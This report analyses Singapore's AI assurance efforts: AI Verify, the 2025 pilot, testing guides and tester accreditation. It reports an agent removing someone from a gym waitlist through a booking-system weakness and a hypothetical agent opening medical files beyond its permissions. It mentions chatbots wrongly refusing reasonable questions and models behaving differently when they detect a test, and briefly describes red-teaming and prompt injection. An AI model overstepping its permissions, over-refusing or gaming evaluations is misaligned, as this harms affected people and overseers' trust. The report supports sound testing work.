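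### The Future of Privacy Forum's conditions for success

The Future of Privacy Forum concluded in 2023 that AI Verify would "likely require greater recognition and adoption" to succeed. It set three conditions: companies must be able to get the tool at little or no cost, IMDA must convince them of its value, and AI Verify must remain relevant to international rules.

IMDA largely met the first condition in June 2023 by making the toolkit free. Companies still have to pay for staff time. X0PA spent two weeks and the airline spent longer, though two weeks is not much for a company whose main product is a hiring model.

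The Forum wanted IMDA to show that AI Verify was technically sound, worked on more and newer kinds of models, and protected commercial secrets. Progress has been mixed. Companies can run the toolkit in-house, which addresses most of the worry about secrecy. But the software described in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* still tests only traditional models, so the airline's problem with Joey would probably recur with a modern chatbot unless the company used Moonshot. The published accounts contain no measurements showing that a system became fairer or more robust after testing.

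Singapore has worked hardest on the third condition, which the Forum considered perhaps the most important. It has mapped AI Verify to the NIST framework twice and to ISO/IEC 42001 once. Canada's AI and Data Act, another framework on the Forum's list, lapsed in parliament in January 2025.

All three conditions concern how attractive AI Verify is to the company that runs the tests. They matter, but a company also needs a reason to produce a report, such as a request from a customer or regulator. Without such requests, companies might not use the tool even if it is free and well mapped to international standards.

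### Evidence of reliance

Neither Singapore Airlines' account nor X0PA's names anyone outside the company who asked for an AI Verify report or acted on one. X0PA says its clients need to trust its software, but doesn't mention any client that made AI Verify a condition of purchase. Private contracts may include such conditions without outsiders knowing.

The Foundation's members include firms that could use AI Verify reports in insurance or audits. Armilla sells protection against AI risks backed by its own assessments, and Ailantis wants to make the behaviour of AI systems insurable. ACCA, an accountancy body, points to its members' skills in assurance and internal controls. None of the three mentions having used an AI Verify report to price insurance or complete an audit. Beamery, another hiring software company, cites a third-party audit as proof that its algorithms are fair. It wrote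 that when joining the Foundation, so it may not have had a chance to use AI Verify, but an outside audit is also stronger evidence than a self-assessment.

The published accounts don't show companies using the crosswalks. Singapore Airlines and X0PA began testing before the first crosswalk was published. X0PA tells customers that it is "ISO certified" and presents AI Verify as an additional credential, but doesn't suggest that its work on one helped with the other.

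In its 2023 parliamentary reply, the ministry suggested that unions could use AI Verify as a basis for discussing workplace AI with employers. A union might, for example, ask a company to show that its promotion software makes similar errors for older and younger staff. This would count as reliance if the union changed its position because of the answer, but the ministry gave no example of a union doing so.

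*Fair hiring first, AI second*, guidance from Tripartite Alliance Limited, which promotes fair employment in Singapore, comes close to incorporating AI Verify. It says employers "may refer to" a framework from IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission for added assurance, but it is unclear whether that framework is AI Verify. The guidance describes it as meant to keep AI-driven decisions fair, transparent and explainable, which sounds more like the older Model AI Governance Framework.

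MAS has gone furthest among financial regulators. It worked with the industry to develop Veritas, a toolkit for checking the fairness of financial firms' AI, and later hosted an event with the AI Verify Foundation and Resaro to launch a version that works with AI Verify. The Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* reports that Resaro's demonstration cut the set-up time from 15 minutes to less than two. The shorter set-up makes the tools easier for a bank to try, and MAS's involvement should make a compliance department more comfortable with them. But the Foundation's account doesn't mention any duty to use the toolkit or any commitment by MAS to accept its results.

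Finance is still the sector where people are most likely to start relying on AI Verify reports. If MAS's new guidelines lead supervisors to ask banks how they tested their models, a bank could show them an AI Verify report, and the supervisor would have to decide whether it was good enough.

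## The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025

In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, outside firms tested applications that all used generative AI. This addressed two problems with the AI Verify toolkit's technical tests. Singapore Airlines couldn't run them on its chatbot, and the companies that could run them were testing their own systems. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, and testing took place between March and May. According to IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025), the pilot would shape standards for AI assurance, which means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. IMDA also wanted the market for independent testing to grow.

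### Participants and ground rules

The pilot brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations with generative AI applications. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The applications included a coding assistant at NCS, an email drafter for Standard Chartered's wealth managers, and a tool at Changi General Hospital that summarises medical reports. Five of the 17 organisations had built their applications for business clients to deploy. One testing firm, Ragas, gave advice but had no application to test.

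The findings are in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The AI Verify Foundation announces three ground rules there and then lists five:

- The application must use at least one large language model (LLM) or multimodal model, which also handles images or sound.
- It must be live or due to go live, so experiments don't qualify.
- The exercise must consist of technical tests, not checks on a company's processes.
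- Testers must test the application, not just the model underneath it.
- The tester must be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The rule about testing the application matters because a chatbot can fail even if its model passes every safety test. A bank's chatbot, for example, could quote last year's fees because its search function found the wrong document. The rule about technical tests excluded almost everything in AI Verify's own checklist, which relies mainly on documents.

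Nine of the applications were in production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Ten served specialist staff, two served all staff, and five served customers or the public. Twelve had a human in the loop, meaning that a person in the workflow could catch mistakes. Only three used an LLM to direct an AI agent, so the pilot provides little evidence about systems that act by themselves.

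Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. Testers checked for inaccurate output in 15 of the 17 applications, breaches of regulations or company rules in nine, harmful content in nine, unfair bias in five, and security problems in three. Some high-priority risks went untested because the pilot was short.

### Test cases and effort

The testers got their test cases in four ways, which the Foundation counted in a chart:

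| Source of test cases | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of rare but non-hostile situations | 10 | Guardrails AI invented travellers with questions for Changi Airport's chatbot. |
| Data specific to the application | 9 | SoftServe used old medical reports from Changi General Hospital. |
| Red teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential designs and instructions. |
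| Ready-made benchmarks | 5 | Parasoft checked NCS's code against standard security rules. |

The text doesn't match the chart. In its summary, the AI Verify Foundation says testers used application-specific data most often and supplemented it with simulation and red teaming. These categories overlap, since testers can simulate data for a specific application, so the difference may come from how one or two cases were classified. The text and table also differ on how testers marked the answers. In the text, 14 applications used LLMs as judges and 13 used human reviewers, but the table reverses these totals. Either way, most testers needed custom material, and few could rely on benchmarks alone.

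Most testers used a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test had taken up much of the time. Two, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours.

A few hundred test cases are enough to find common faults, but finding rare ones takes far more. To have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI gave in a guest article in the pilot report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and with 300 it is about 3%.

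### False refusals at Changi Airport

AskMax is a chatbot that answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, shops and transport. Changi Airport Group worried that the chatbot might invent facts, use toxic language or refuse to answer reasonable questions. A chatbot with strict filters could, for example, decline to explain how to carry medicine through security because the question mentions drugs.

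The pilot report defines the false-refusal metric as the percentage of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered and had the information to answer. Guardrails AI generated about 100 simulated conversations on each topic from a copy of the airport's knowledge base. Its judge for this metric was a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, based on refusals the firm had observed. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the firm needed three or four rounds of adjustment before this judge and two others, for invented facts and toxic language, matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. The firm's reviewers then checked a sample from every topic by hand.

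The false refusal rate is the share of refusals that were wrong, so it depends partly on how many improper questions the chatbot refuses. Suppose a chatbot receives 950 questions it should answer and 50 it should refuse. If it refuses all 50 and wrongly refuses 10 of the others, its false refusal rate is 10/60, or 17%. A worse chatbot that refuses the same 10 but answers all 50 improper questions has a rate of 10/10, or 100%. Both refuse about 1% of travellers' reasonable questions, and the airport would want that figure too.

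PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, tested the same chatbot for harmful content. Its software sent about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, such as hate and illegal activities, and refined them based on the chatbot's replies. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information. PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack and reported the average number of steps an attack needed.

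There is no accepted threshold for how many steps are enough for a public chatbot, so the airport relied on its own expectations. A lender using AI Verify must likewise decide for itself how large a fairness gap is acceptable. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with the bare models on its leaderboard, but AskMax has filters and a document search, which make it considerably different from a bare model.

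This half of the Changi tests took about 50 hours of work by the airport, 50 by PRISM Eval and a week by the chatbot's developer, or roughly 140 hours in total. That is above the range the Foundation gives for many pairs.

### Altered alerts at Tookitaki

Tookitaki sells software that helps banks detect money laundering. When the software flags a customer, an investigator has to work out why and record a decision. Tookitaki's assistant, FinMate, summarizes the case and answers the investigator's questions. The main risk was a wrong name, date or amount in the summary, which could lead the investigator to clear a criminal or report an innocent customer.

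The testing firm Resaro measured the summaries' precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall, the share of key facts that are stated correctly. For example, if a case has ten key facts and the summary states nine, eight of them correctly, precision is 8/9 (89%) and recall is 8/10 (80%). Resaro needed both measures because a summary that stated only one fact, correctly, would have perfect precision but 10% recall.

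No client data was available, so Resaro created artificial cases with known facts. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) lists 400 for the summaries: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 that Resaro deliberately damaged with errors such as misspelt names, nonsense in empty fields, negative ages and contradictory fields. The pilot report calls the 100 damaged cases "queries", but the case study lists them separately from the 300 questions that Resaro put to FinMate's chatbot. Some of those questions tested for misuse, such as by asking for another customer's personal data.

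An LLM extracted the facts from FinMate's text, and ordinary code compared them with the correct ones. This split is sensible because comparing $5,000 with $50,000 doesn't take judgement. But if the LLM overlooks an amount in the text, the test wrongly marks FinMate down for omitting it.

The damaged cases are harder to score. If the record gives a customer's age as −5, FinMate could repeat the figure, leave it out or warn the investigator. Repeating it is faithful to the record but unhelpful. The case study doesn't give the scoring rule for such answers, though one of its lessons is that developers should tell the system explicitly how to handle bad data.

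The work took about 150 hours, 120 of them by Resaro, and cost about S$290 in computing. Hewlett Packard Enterprise provided most of the LLM access for free.

### The four recommendations

The Foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot, the first of which is "Test what matters". This is hard because published lists of AI risks are long, there are few precedents for automating this kind of work, and free text is hard to mark. Some pairs started from a full list of risks and narrowed it down, which makes the choice easier to defend to a regulator. Others, including Changi Airport's, started from what worried the company and its users, which is faster.

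Choosing the metric takes care too. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source supports a summary or merely that the source doesn't contradict it. If a summary adds that a patient felt well, and the medical report doesn't mention how the patient felt, the summary is faithful only in the weaker sense. An overall quality score can also hide a serious mistake, such as the wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report.

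Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding test data that was fit for purpose, the most common problem reported. Even Changi General Hospital, which had years of patient records, needed people to annotate them again before software could use them for scoring. The Foundation advises companies to budget for engineers' and experts' time.

"Look under the hood" means testing the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. The hospital's tool extracts facts from medical reports and then recommends how often to monitor the patient. SoftServe checked the extracted facts against an expert's version, then ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. If the final answer is wrong, the hospital can tell whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Both checks used simple scripts, which reduced the need for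 an LLM judge. Testing the intermediate steps takes more work, and the Foundation recommends it mainly where the stakes are high.

The last recommendation is "Use LLMs as judges, but with skill and caution". LLM judges are useful mainly because people can't read tens of thousands of answers, and a simple rule can't decide whether a reply is offensive or a translation is good. But Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the testing firms, warned that an LLM judge depends heavily on its instructions and that its reasoning is hard to audit. The judge may also be biased when it comes from the same family as the application's model, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

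A hypothetical example shows why the Foundation wants people to calibrate these judges. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 67 answers, 18 harmful and 49 harmless. The company would then measure a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers would be harmless.

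The choice of which answers people review also matters. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes tests of a Malaysian customer service chatbot in which experts reviewed only high-risk answers with low safety scores. In the invented example, such a review would correct the 49 false alarms but miss the two harmful answers that the judge passed. Guardrails AI sampled answers from every topic, so its reviewers at least had a chance of finding such mistakes. The Foundation expects some testers to move to smaller models or fixed rules, which are cheaper and easier to inspect.

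### How much the pilot proves

IMDA and the Foundation did not seek access to the test results, so the pilot report describes how firms tested 17 applications but gives no failure rates. Readers can't use it to judge how safe the applications were, or easily tell which ones did badly. The lack of government access probably helped with recruitment, since few banks would volunteer for a test if the government were going to read the results.

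The participants also volunteered, and a company that lets an outside firm attack its chatbot is probably more careful than most, so the results wouldn't have represented the market even if they had been published. The testers had a product to sell and stood to benefit from recommendations that call for expert help. The finding about test data is more credible because it is inconvenient for both companies and testers. The advice to replace LLM judges with something cheaper where possible is also more credible.

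The pilot also couldn't show whether two testers would reach the same verdict. Changi Airport had two testers, but they tested different risks with different tools. Participants asked for standards that would make results consistent between testers, which suggests they didn't expect such consistency yet.

The pilot is also poor evidence that companies use AI Verify. Ten testers ran their tests on their own platforms, and the others used custom scripts and their existing libraries. The report doesn't name the Foundation's own Moonshot among these tools. MIND Interview, a hiring software company, measured bias with impact ratios, which aren't among the AI Verify toolkit's documented measures.

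The pilot had more influence on Singapore's later work. IMDA drew on it for a testing guide, according to the agency's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) names the first five testing firms that the Foundation accredited, all of which had taken part in the pilot.

### The Global AI Assurance Sandbox

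On 7 July 2025 IMDA and the Foundation made the pilot a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. They widened it to cover AI agents and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions take control of an application (MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025)).

The sandbox mainly offers introductions, guidance and publicity. It doesn't relax any rules during the trial, as regulators' sandboxes often do, or provide a place to run the tests. A company applies, chooses a tester and agrees on commercial terms, and the two have up to three months to finish the tests and write a case study. The application must add something new to what IMDA and the Foundation already know.

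AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the other terms. The results stay with the company and its tester unless they agree to share them. IMDA and the Foundation were working towards paying part of the tester's fee, with preference for tests conducted in Singapore. Participants can choose not to use IMDA's guide or Moonshot, but IMDA and the Foundation want to know why. Singapore's regulators may observe unless a participant refuses. Applicants shouldn't expect regulatory certainty even if a regulator gets involved, so a bank could complete the Sandbox with MAS observing and still not know whether MAS would accept the tests.

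By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total almost certainly includes the pilot. Roy Choudhury's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts the 30 from February 2025, when the pilot began, and the pilot's 17 plus the 13 in the latest group make 30. Excluding the pilot, the Sandbox had therefore added about 13 applications in ten months, a slower pace than the pilot's 17 in three. The programme's web page, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*, still showed the same totals at the start of December 2026, though the Foundation may not have updated them.

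Three of the 13 deployers (NCS, Changi General Hospital and Fourtitude) had also been in the pilot, and all three returned with a different tester. Companies rarely repeat an exercise they found useless, so this is modest evidence that they found outside testing useful, at least with the government arranging introductions.

Some Sandbox case studies also give more detail than the two pilot cases above. AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* covers a chatbot that managers at the property company City Developments use to look up business figures. Each manager may see only certain kinds of data. Knovel Engineering tested the chatbot with about 1,000 interactions in all, using seven accounts with different permissions across four areas of the business.

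The chatbot refused an indirect request for forbidden data at the start of a conversation but answered the same request after several legitimate questions. Knovel also found that the chatbot sometimes replied "unknown" when the figure existed. Knovel's other, weaker example of inconsistency is that the chatbot gave a property's average remaining lease as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another. The case study calls this more than a rounding difference, but 0.0177 rounds to 0.02.

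City Developments fixed the faults and Knovel tested again. In the second test, the leak was gone and the figures were consistent, but the chatbot refused to explain how it had reached its answers, which it had done properly in the first test. The two rounds took Knovel about 240 hours and City Developments about 50. The case study gives no failure rates, so a reader can't tell how often the leak occurred. It is still much better evidence than the AI Verify success stories, because it describes specific faults, which of them the company fixed, and a new fault that the fixes caused.

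## Testing guides and the accreditation of testing firms

Most pairs in the 2025 pilot had to design their own tests. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), participants wanted industry standards on what to test and how, more automation, and a framework for accrediting testers. IMDA has since published two testing guides, one for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and one for AI agents, and the Foundation has begun accrediting testing firms.

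### The Starter Kit for LLM applications

IMDA released the first guide, the Starter Kit, as a draft in 2025 and as version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented. The kit is voluntary and mainly covers tests that a company runs before launch.

The guide has three steps. A company first decides which risks matter for its application, how much testing they warrant and what results it will accept. It then tests the application's outputs. If something looks wrong or the stakes are high, it also tests the application's internal components. Finally, it compares the results with its thresholds and decides whether to launch, make changes or test again.

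IMDA covers five risks, shown here with invented examples:

| Risk | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | An insurer's chatbot promises a benefit that the policy doesn't include. |
| Bias in decision making | A hiring tool gives the same answers a lower score when the applicant is a woman. |
| Undesirable content | A homework helper insults a pupil's religion. |
| Data leakage | A clinic's chatbot tells one patient about another's diagnosis. |
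| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Hidden text on a web page makes a travel assistant recommend a fraudulent site. |

A company tests most thoroughly for failures that could harm people, break the law or damage its reputation. In IMDA's example of an internal medical chatbot, inaccuracy and bias come first, and data leakage matters less because outsiders can't use the chatbot. That reasoning is risky, because City Developments' internal chatbot gave managers data they had no permission to see, though only after several legitimate questions. IMDA recommends a few simple tests even for minor risks, but these would probably have missed that leak.

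Output tests treat the application as a black box, so they can miss a faulty component when the final answer is correct. Component tests can find such faults. For example, a shop's chatbot might give the right refund period even though its search function found the wrong document, and then give the wrong period when the refund policy changes. Testers can check a component by itself, or switch it off and see how the application's answers change.

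IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for riskier applications. These numbers are practical for a small company but too low to find rare failures. In a footnote, IMDA repeats the pilot report's figure of 10,000 prompts for finding very rare failures, but that figure is also far too low.

### A test of false refusals

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Before testing, the chain decides that the chatbot may refuse at most 5% of reasonable questions and must never explain how to make a dangerous drug. The chain writes 200 reasonable questions, including some with alarming words (such as "What kills head lice?"), and 100 dangerous ones.

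| | Limit set in advance | First test | After changing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable questions refused | 10 of 200 (5%) | 14 (7%) | 6 (3%) |
| Dangerous questions answered | 0 of 100 | 0 | 2 |

The chatbot fails the first test because it refuses too many reasonable questions. Nine of the 14 refusals involve the word "overdose", including one to a parent whose child has swallowed tablets. The chain runs those nine questions through the chatbot's input filter alone and finds that their danger scores are just above the level at which the filter blocks a question.

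The chain raises that level and repeats the whole test. The chatbot now refuses only 3% of reasonable questions, but it fails again because it answers two dangerous ones. The chain needs a filter that can tell reasonable questions from dangerous ones, since a looser or stricter setting will only replace one fault with the other.

The pharmacy's refusal rate is easier to interpret than Changi Airport's because it doesn't depend on how many improper questions the chatbot refuses.

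A chatbot that refuses 7% of all reasonable questions would still pass a 200-question test with a 5% limit by chance about one time in six. IMDA recommends repeating tests and calculating confidence intervals, which would help the chain avoid reading too much into a narrow pass.

### Why there is no universal pass mark

IMDA rejects a single pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. Each organisation sets its own threshold. IMDA took the same position with AI Verify, but the Starter Kit has much more advice on choosing a threshold.

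IMDA recommends "hard gates" for failures that nobody should tolerate, such as a chatbot producing sexual content about children. The threshold on a benchmark for such content should be zero. Where no absolute limit exists, a company can compare its application with the people who used to do the work, similar products, an earlier version or the underlying model.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe answers, which agencies can adjust. An application tested on all 1,600 could give 80 unsafe answers and still meet the default, though many of the prompts are deliberate provocations that ordinary users wouldn't send. A single failure on a high-stakes subject requires investigation whatever the overall score.

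The Starter Kit also recommends that companies set thresholds before they see the results and that they report uncertainty, two safeguards that AI Verify lacks. A company may loosen a threshold afterwards if it documents a good reason, such as a later safeguard that catches the error. But the company itself judges whether the reason is good, and it doesn't have to show anyone the original threshold.

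IMDA describes two kinds of bias test. Parity testing compares results between groups, as in the earlier loan example. Perturbation testing changes one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the gender on a CV, and checks whether the decision changes. It is useful when nobody knows the correct decision.

In IMDA's case study on bias, the testing firm Asenion gave MIND Interview's hiring software the same interview answers from invented candidates of different genders and races, then applied the US four-fifths rule for hiring. IMDA has thus published an example of the rough threshold that AI Verify left out, but it doesn't recommend the rule as a general limit.

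IMDA also says the AI Verify toolkit has ten fairness measures, two more than the toolkit's documentation lists. The extra two are "Disparate Impact" and "Equal Parity", which compares the number of people in each group who get a favourable decision. Companies should check that the software includes these measures before planning a test that uses either one.

### Links to AI Verify, NIST and ISO

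IMDA presents the Starter Kit as a way to achieve two outcomes in the AI Verify checklist. Outcome 4.1 calls for regular tests for safety and possible harms, and outcome 7.2 calls for tests for bias. The checklist leaves the choice of test largely to the company, so the Starter Kit adds detailed guidance that the checklist lacks.

IMDA also describes the guide as aligned with MEASURE 1 and 2 in NIST's framework, which cover choosing metrics and evaluating systems, and with group A.6 in ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the AI system's life cycle. These references are much less detailed than the crosswalks, but they may be more useful to a company because following the guide produces test results that it can show to others. The pharmacy could send its results to an American customer who asked about MEASURE 2, and give them to an ISO auditor as evidence of testing.

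The auditor would need other records for the rest of A.6, and neither the auditor nor the customer has to accept the pharmacy's thresholds.

### Project Moonshot and the regional benchmarks

Project Moonshot is the open-source software meant to run the Starter Kit's tests. IMDA launched it in 2024, and the AI Verify Foundation has developed it since. The Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that a user connects an application, enters its access key and selects a test. Moonshot sends the prompts, and an evaluator, which can be a fixed rule or another model, marks the replies. Moonshot also supports red teaming.

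To test for harmful content, Moonshot includes nine of the 12 categories in the public version of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark, with 100 prompts in each. Moonshot's developers paired the benchmark with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, because it missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives they considered.

The Moonshot instructions describe a version of the Starter Kit with only four risks, which leaves out bias in decision making. To test for that bias, IMDA points companies to the AI Verify toolkit and says they can also use its fairness tests on LLM applications. A company would presumably have to convert each written answer into a decision, such as "recommended" or "not recommended", before the toolkit could compare error rates.

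IMDA lists AILuminate as suited to Western contexts, so Singapore and its neighbours also need other tests. RabakBench, from the government's technology agency, includes a conversation in Singlish, the local form of English, about selling illegal vapes in a train station toilet. A filter trained mainly on American examples might not detect the offence.

In January 2026, IMDA was developing three benchmarks for Singapore, on general facts, law and undesirable content, and two for ASEAN, on general facts and undesirable content. It planned to add the Singapore benchmarks to Moonshot "by 2026", presumably meaning by the end of that year, and the ASEAN ones progressively from 2026.

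There is no clear sign that any of the five had appeared by early December. In July, AI Verify Foundation advertised Moonshot as "now integrated with Starter Kit", but this could refer to tests that already existed. The foundation's list of press releases, which runs to October, includes no announcement of a regional benchmark. It also includes none for either Starter Kit, so IMDA may have added some benchmarks without publicity.

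The delay matters because results are easiest to compare when companies use common benchmarks. Two Singapore law firms could compare their chatbots' scores on a shared legal benchmark, but not on questions each had written for itself. In the meantime, companies can use RabakBench or SGHateCheck, which has more than 20,000 prompts for testing hate speech in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish.

### The Starter Kit for agents

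The first Starter Kit was for applications that produce text, but agents can also send emails, spend money and change records. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* announced in January 2026 that IMDA was preparing guidelines for testing agents, and IMDA released the second kit on 14 October.

According to Nadzri, the kit has four steps: identifying the risks, designing the tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. Chee reported that testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

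Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave an example of why it matters how an agent completes a task. Someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. It could have passed a test that checked only whether it had booked the class.

Counting forbidden access as a failure can lower an agent's score a lot. Suppose an insurer tests an agent on 100 claims, and the agent pays the right amount on 94. The insurer then finds in the logs that the agent also opened another customer's medical file in nine of those 94 cases. The agent's success rate is 94% on outcomes alone, but 85% if those nine cases count as failures.

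Testers must also decide how strictly to judge the steps an agent takes. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) distinguishes agents with a fixed workflow from those that can choose their own. An agent that issues refunds may have to check the customer's identity, then the order, then the payment, so the order of its steps matters. A research agent can reach a good answer by many routes, and a test that required one route would wrongly fail the others. For agents that can choose their own workflow, the institute recommends checking milestones, such as whether the agent updated the right file. It also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claimed to have done.

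After a joint testing exercise on agents, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise reported that assessing the steps an agent takes is as important as assessing the outcome. It found that an agent's recorded reasoning can reveal unsafe thinking even when no harm follows. It also recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly because a model that detects it is in a simulation may behave differently.

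Checking the path is expensive because one task can produce pages of logs. Singapore AISI acknowledges that analysing them reliably, at scale and on a limited budget is still an open problem. A company could therefore follow the kit, collect all the right evidence and still miss a forbidden step.

### The accreditation programme

Companies using either guide still have to find someone competent to run the tests. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026) says capable AI testing firms are hard to identify because there is no clear definition of a qualified one. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, summed up companies' concern as "who can I trust as a tester?" (Md Nur, *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*).

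The Foundation's answer is the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which it announced in May 2026 and launched on 14 October. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria:

- **Technical competence:** the Foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guides such as the Starter Kit.
- **Good standing:** the firm needs a relevant track record and must commit to business activity in Singapore.
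- **Finances:** the firm must be financially sustainable.
- **Operations:** it must have the capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope:** what it declares must match what it can do.

The programme is open to firms that offer a testing service for generative AI, but not to those that only sell testing software. It charges no application or accreditation fees. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and to renew, a firm must show that it is still competent and meet any updated criteria. Annual renewal makes sense because testing guidance is still developing, with the guide for agents only a few weeks old.

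The Foundation accredits firms for their competence to test for particular risks. Accreditation doesn't certify that any AI system is safe, and Ng stressed that it doesn't cover every type of AI system. Buyers therefore need to check the scope of a firm's accreditation.

Even a good test covers the application only as it was on the day of testing, so the pharmacy would need new tests if it replaced its chatbot's model a week later. The Foundation says that emergent risks, differences in deployment and connections to other companies' systems may also need separate attention. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risks.

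The programme covers only generative AI, so it also leaves out much of AI Verify. For example, a bank that wanted an outside firm to rerun the toolkit's fairness tests on a credit model couldn't use this accreditation to identify competent firms.

### The first five firms

The Foundation's first accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot.

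The firms' experience in the pilot is some evidence of competence, since they had already dealt with poor test data, unreliable LLM judges and nervous clients. AIDX, for example, tested a public health chatbot with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 hostile prompts. But the Foundation never saw the pilot's test results, so it couldn't tell from a firm's participation whether the firm had missed serious faults. The accreditation's technical assessment may have checked for this, though the Foundation describes it only in general terms.

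The process is also somewhat circular. IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write the Starter Kit, which the Foundation then used as a guide for assessing firms from the pilot. Learning from experienced testers makes sense, but this process is unlikely to reveal bad habits they share.

A stronger check would be to give every applicant the same chatbot with, say, 20 deliberate faults. If one firm found 18 and another found nine, buyers would learn something they couldn't learn from a track record. Laboratories in other fields routinely compare their results on identical samples.

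Resaro also has a conflict of interest. IMDA lists it as a premier member of the Foundation, which had more than 200 members by January 2026. This gives Resaro some influence over the body that accredited it. There is no evidence that this affected the decision, but a cautious buyer would want to know who assessed Resaro and whether its representative stayed out of the process.

The market looks small. Sixteen testing firms joined the pilot, and fewer than a third of them were in the first accredited group. Seven firms had expressed early interest by May, according to Md Nur. They were the five accredited firms, Ernst & Young and the British company Advai. The Foundation's announcements give no figures for applications or rejections, so Ernst & Young and Advai may have applied later, been rejected or never applied. The condition about business in Singapore may also put off some foreign specialists.

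Visible demand is modest too. The pilot and the Sandbox together covered 30 applications in about 15 months, or roughly 24 a year, which would be about five tests a year for each of five firms. The firms surely have private clients too, but nobody seems to have published a figure for the whole market. The Foundation offers accredited firms introductions to customers, which suggests it doesn't expect accreditation alone to bring in enough work.

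### Recognition abroad

No foreign government or accreditation body appears to recognise the programme. PwC Singapore could show its accreditation to a hospital in London, for example, but the hospital would have to decide for itself how much to rely on it.

Accreditation under ISO's conformity-assessment standards is easier to use across borders. In that system, a national accreditation body assesses firms that test, inspect or certify against an agreed standard. UKAS, the British accreditation body, uses ISO/IEC 17021-1 to assess firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS says it gave its first accreditation in this field to BSI after a pilot. PECB, a training and certification company, says other countries recognise certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies through a mutual recognition arrangement.

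| | Singapore's tester accreditation | UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms assessed | Firms that test generative AI applications | Firms that certify how companies manage AI |
| Assessor | AI Verify Foundation | UKAS |
| Basis | The Foundation's criteria and guides such as the Starter Kit | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Impartiality | Not among the published criteria | Assessed |
| Recognition abroad | None announced | Mutual recognition arrangement |

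Impartiality is the most worrying gap, because a tester depends on the client for its fee and may hope for more work. The Foundation may consider impartiality when it assesses a firm's good standing, but doesn't list it as a criterion. ISO-style accreditation covers impartiality, but a firm accredited to certify management systems may have no skill in testing a chatbot by attacking it.

The UK considered accrediting AI assurance firms more broadly. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the English accountancy body ICAEW, explains that UKAS would check the firms' competence, impartiality and consistency. The main drawback was that there were too few technical standards, and those were limited in scope. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the British technology department, DSIT, instead prioritised building an AI assurance profession with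 recognised skills and qualifications.

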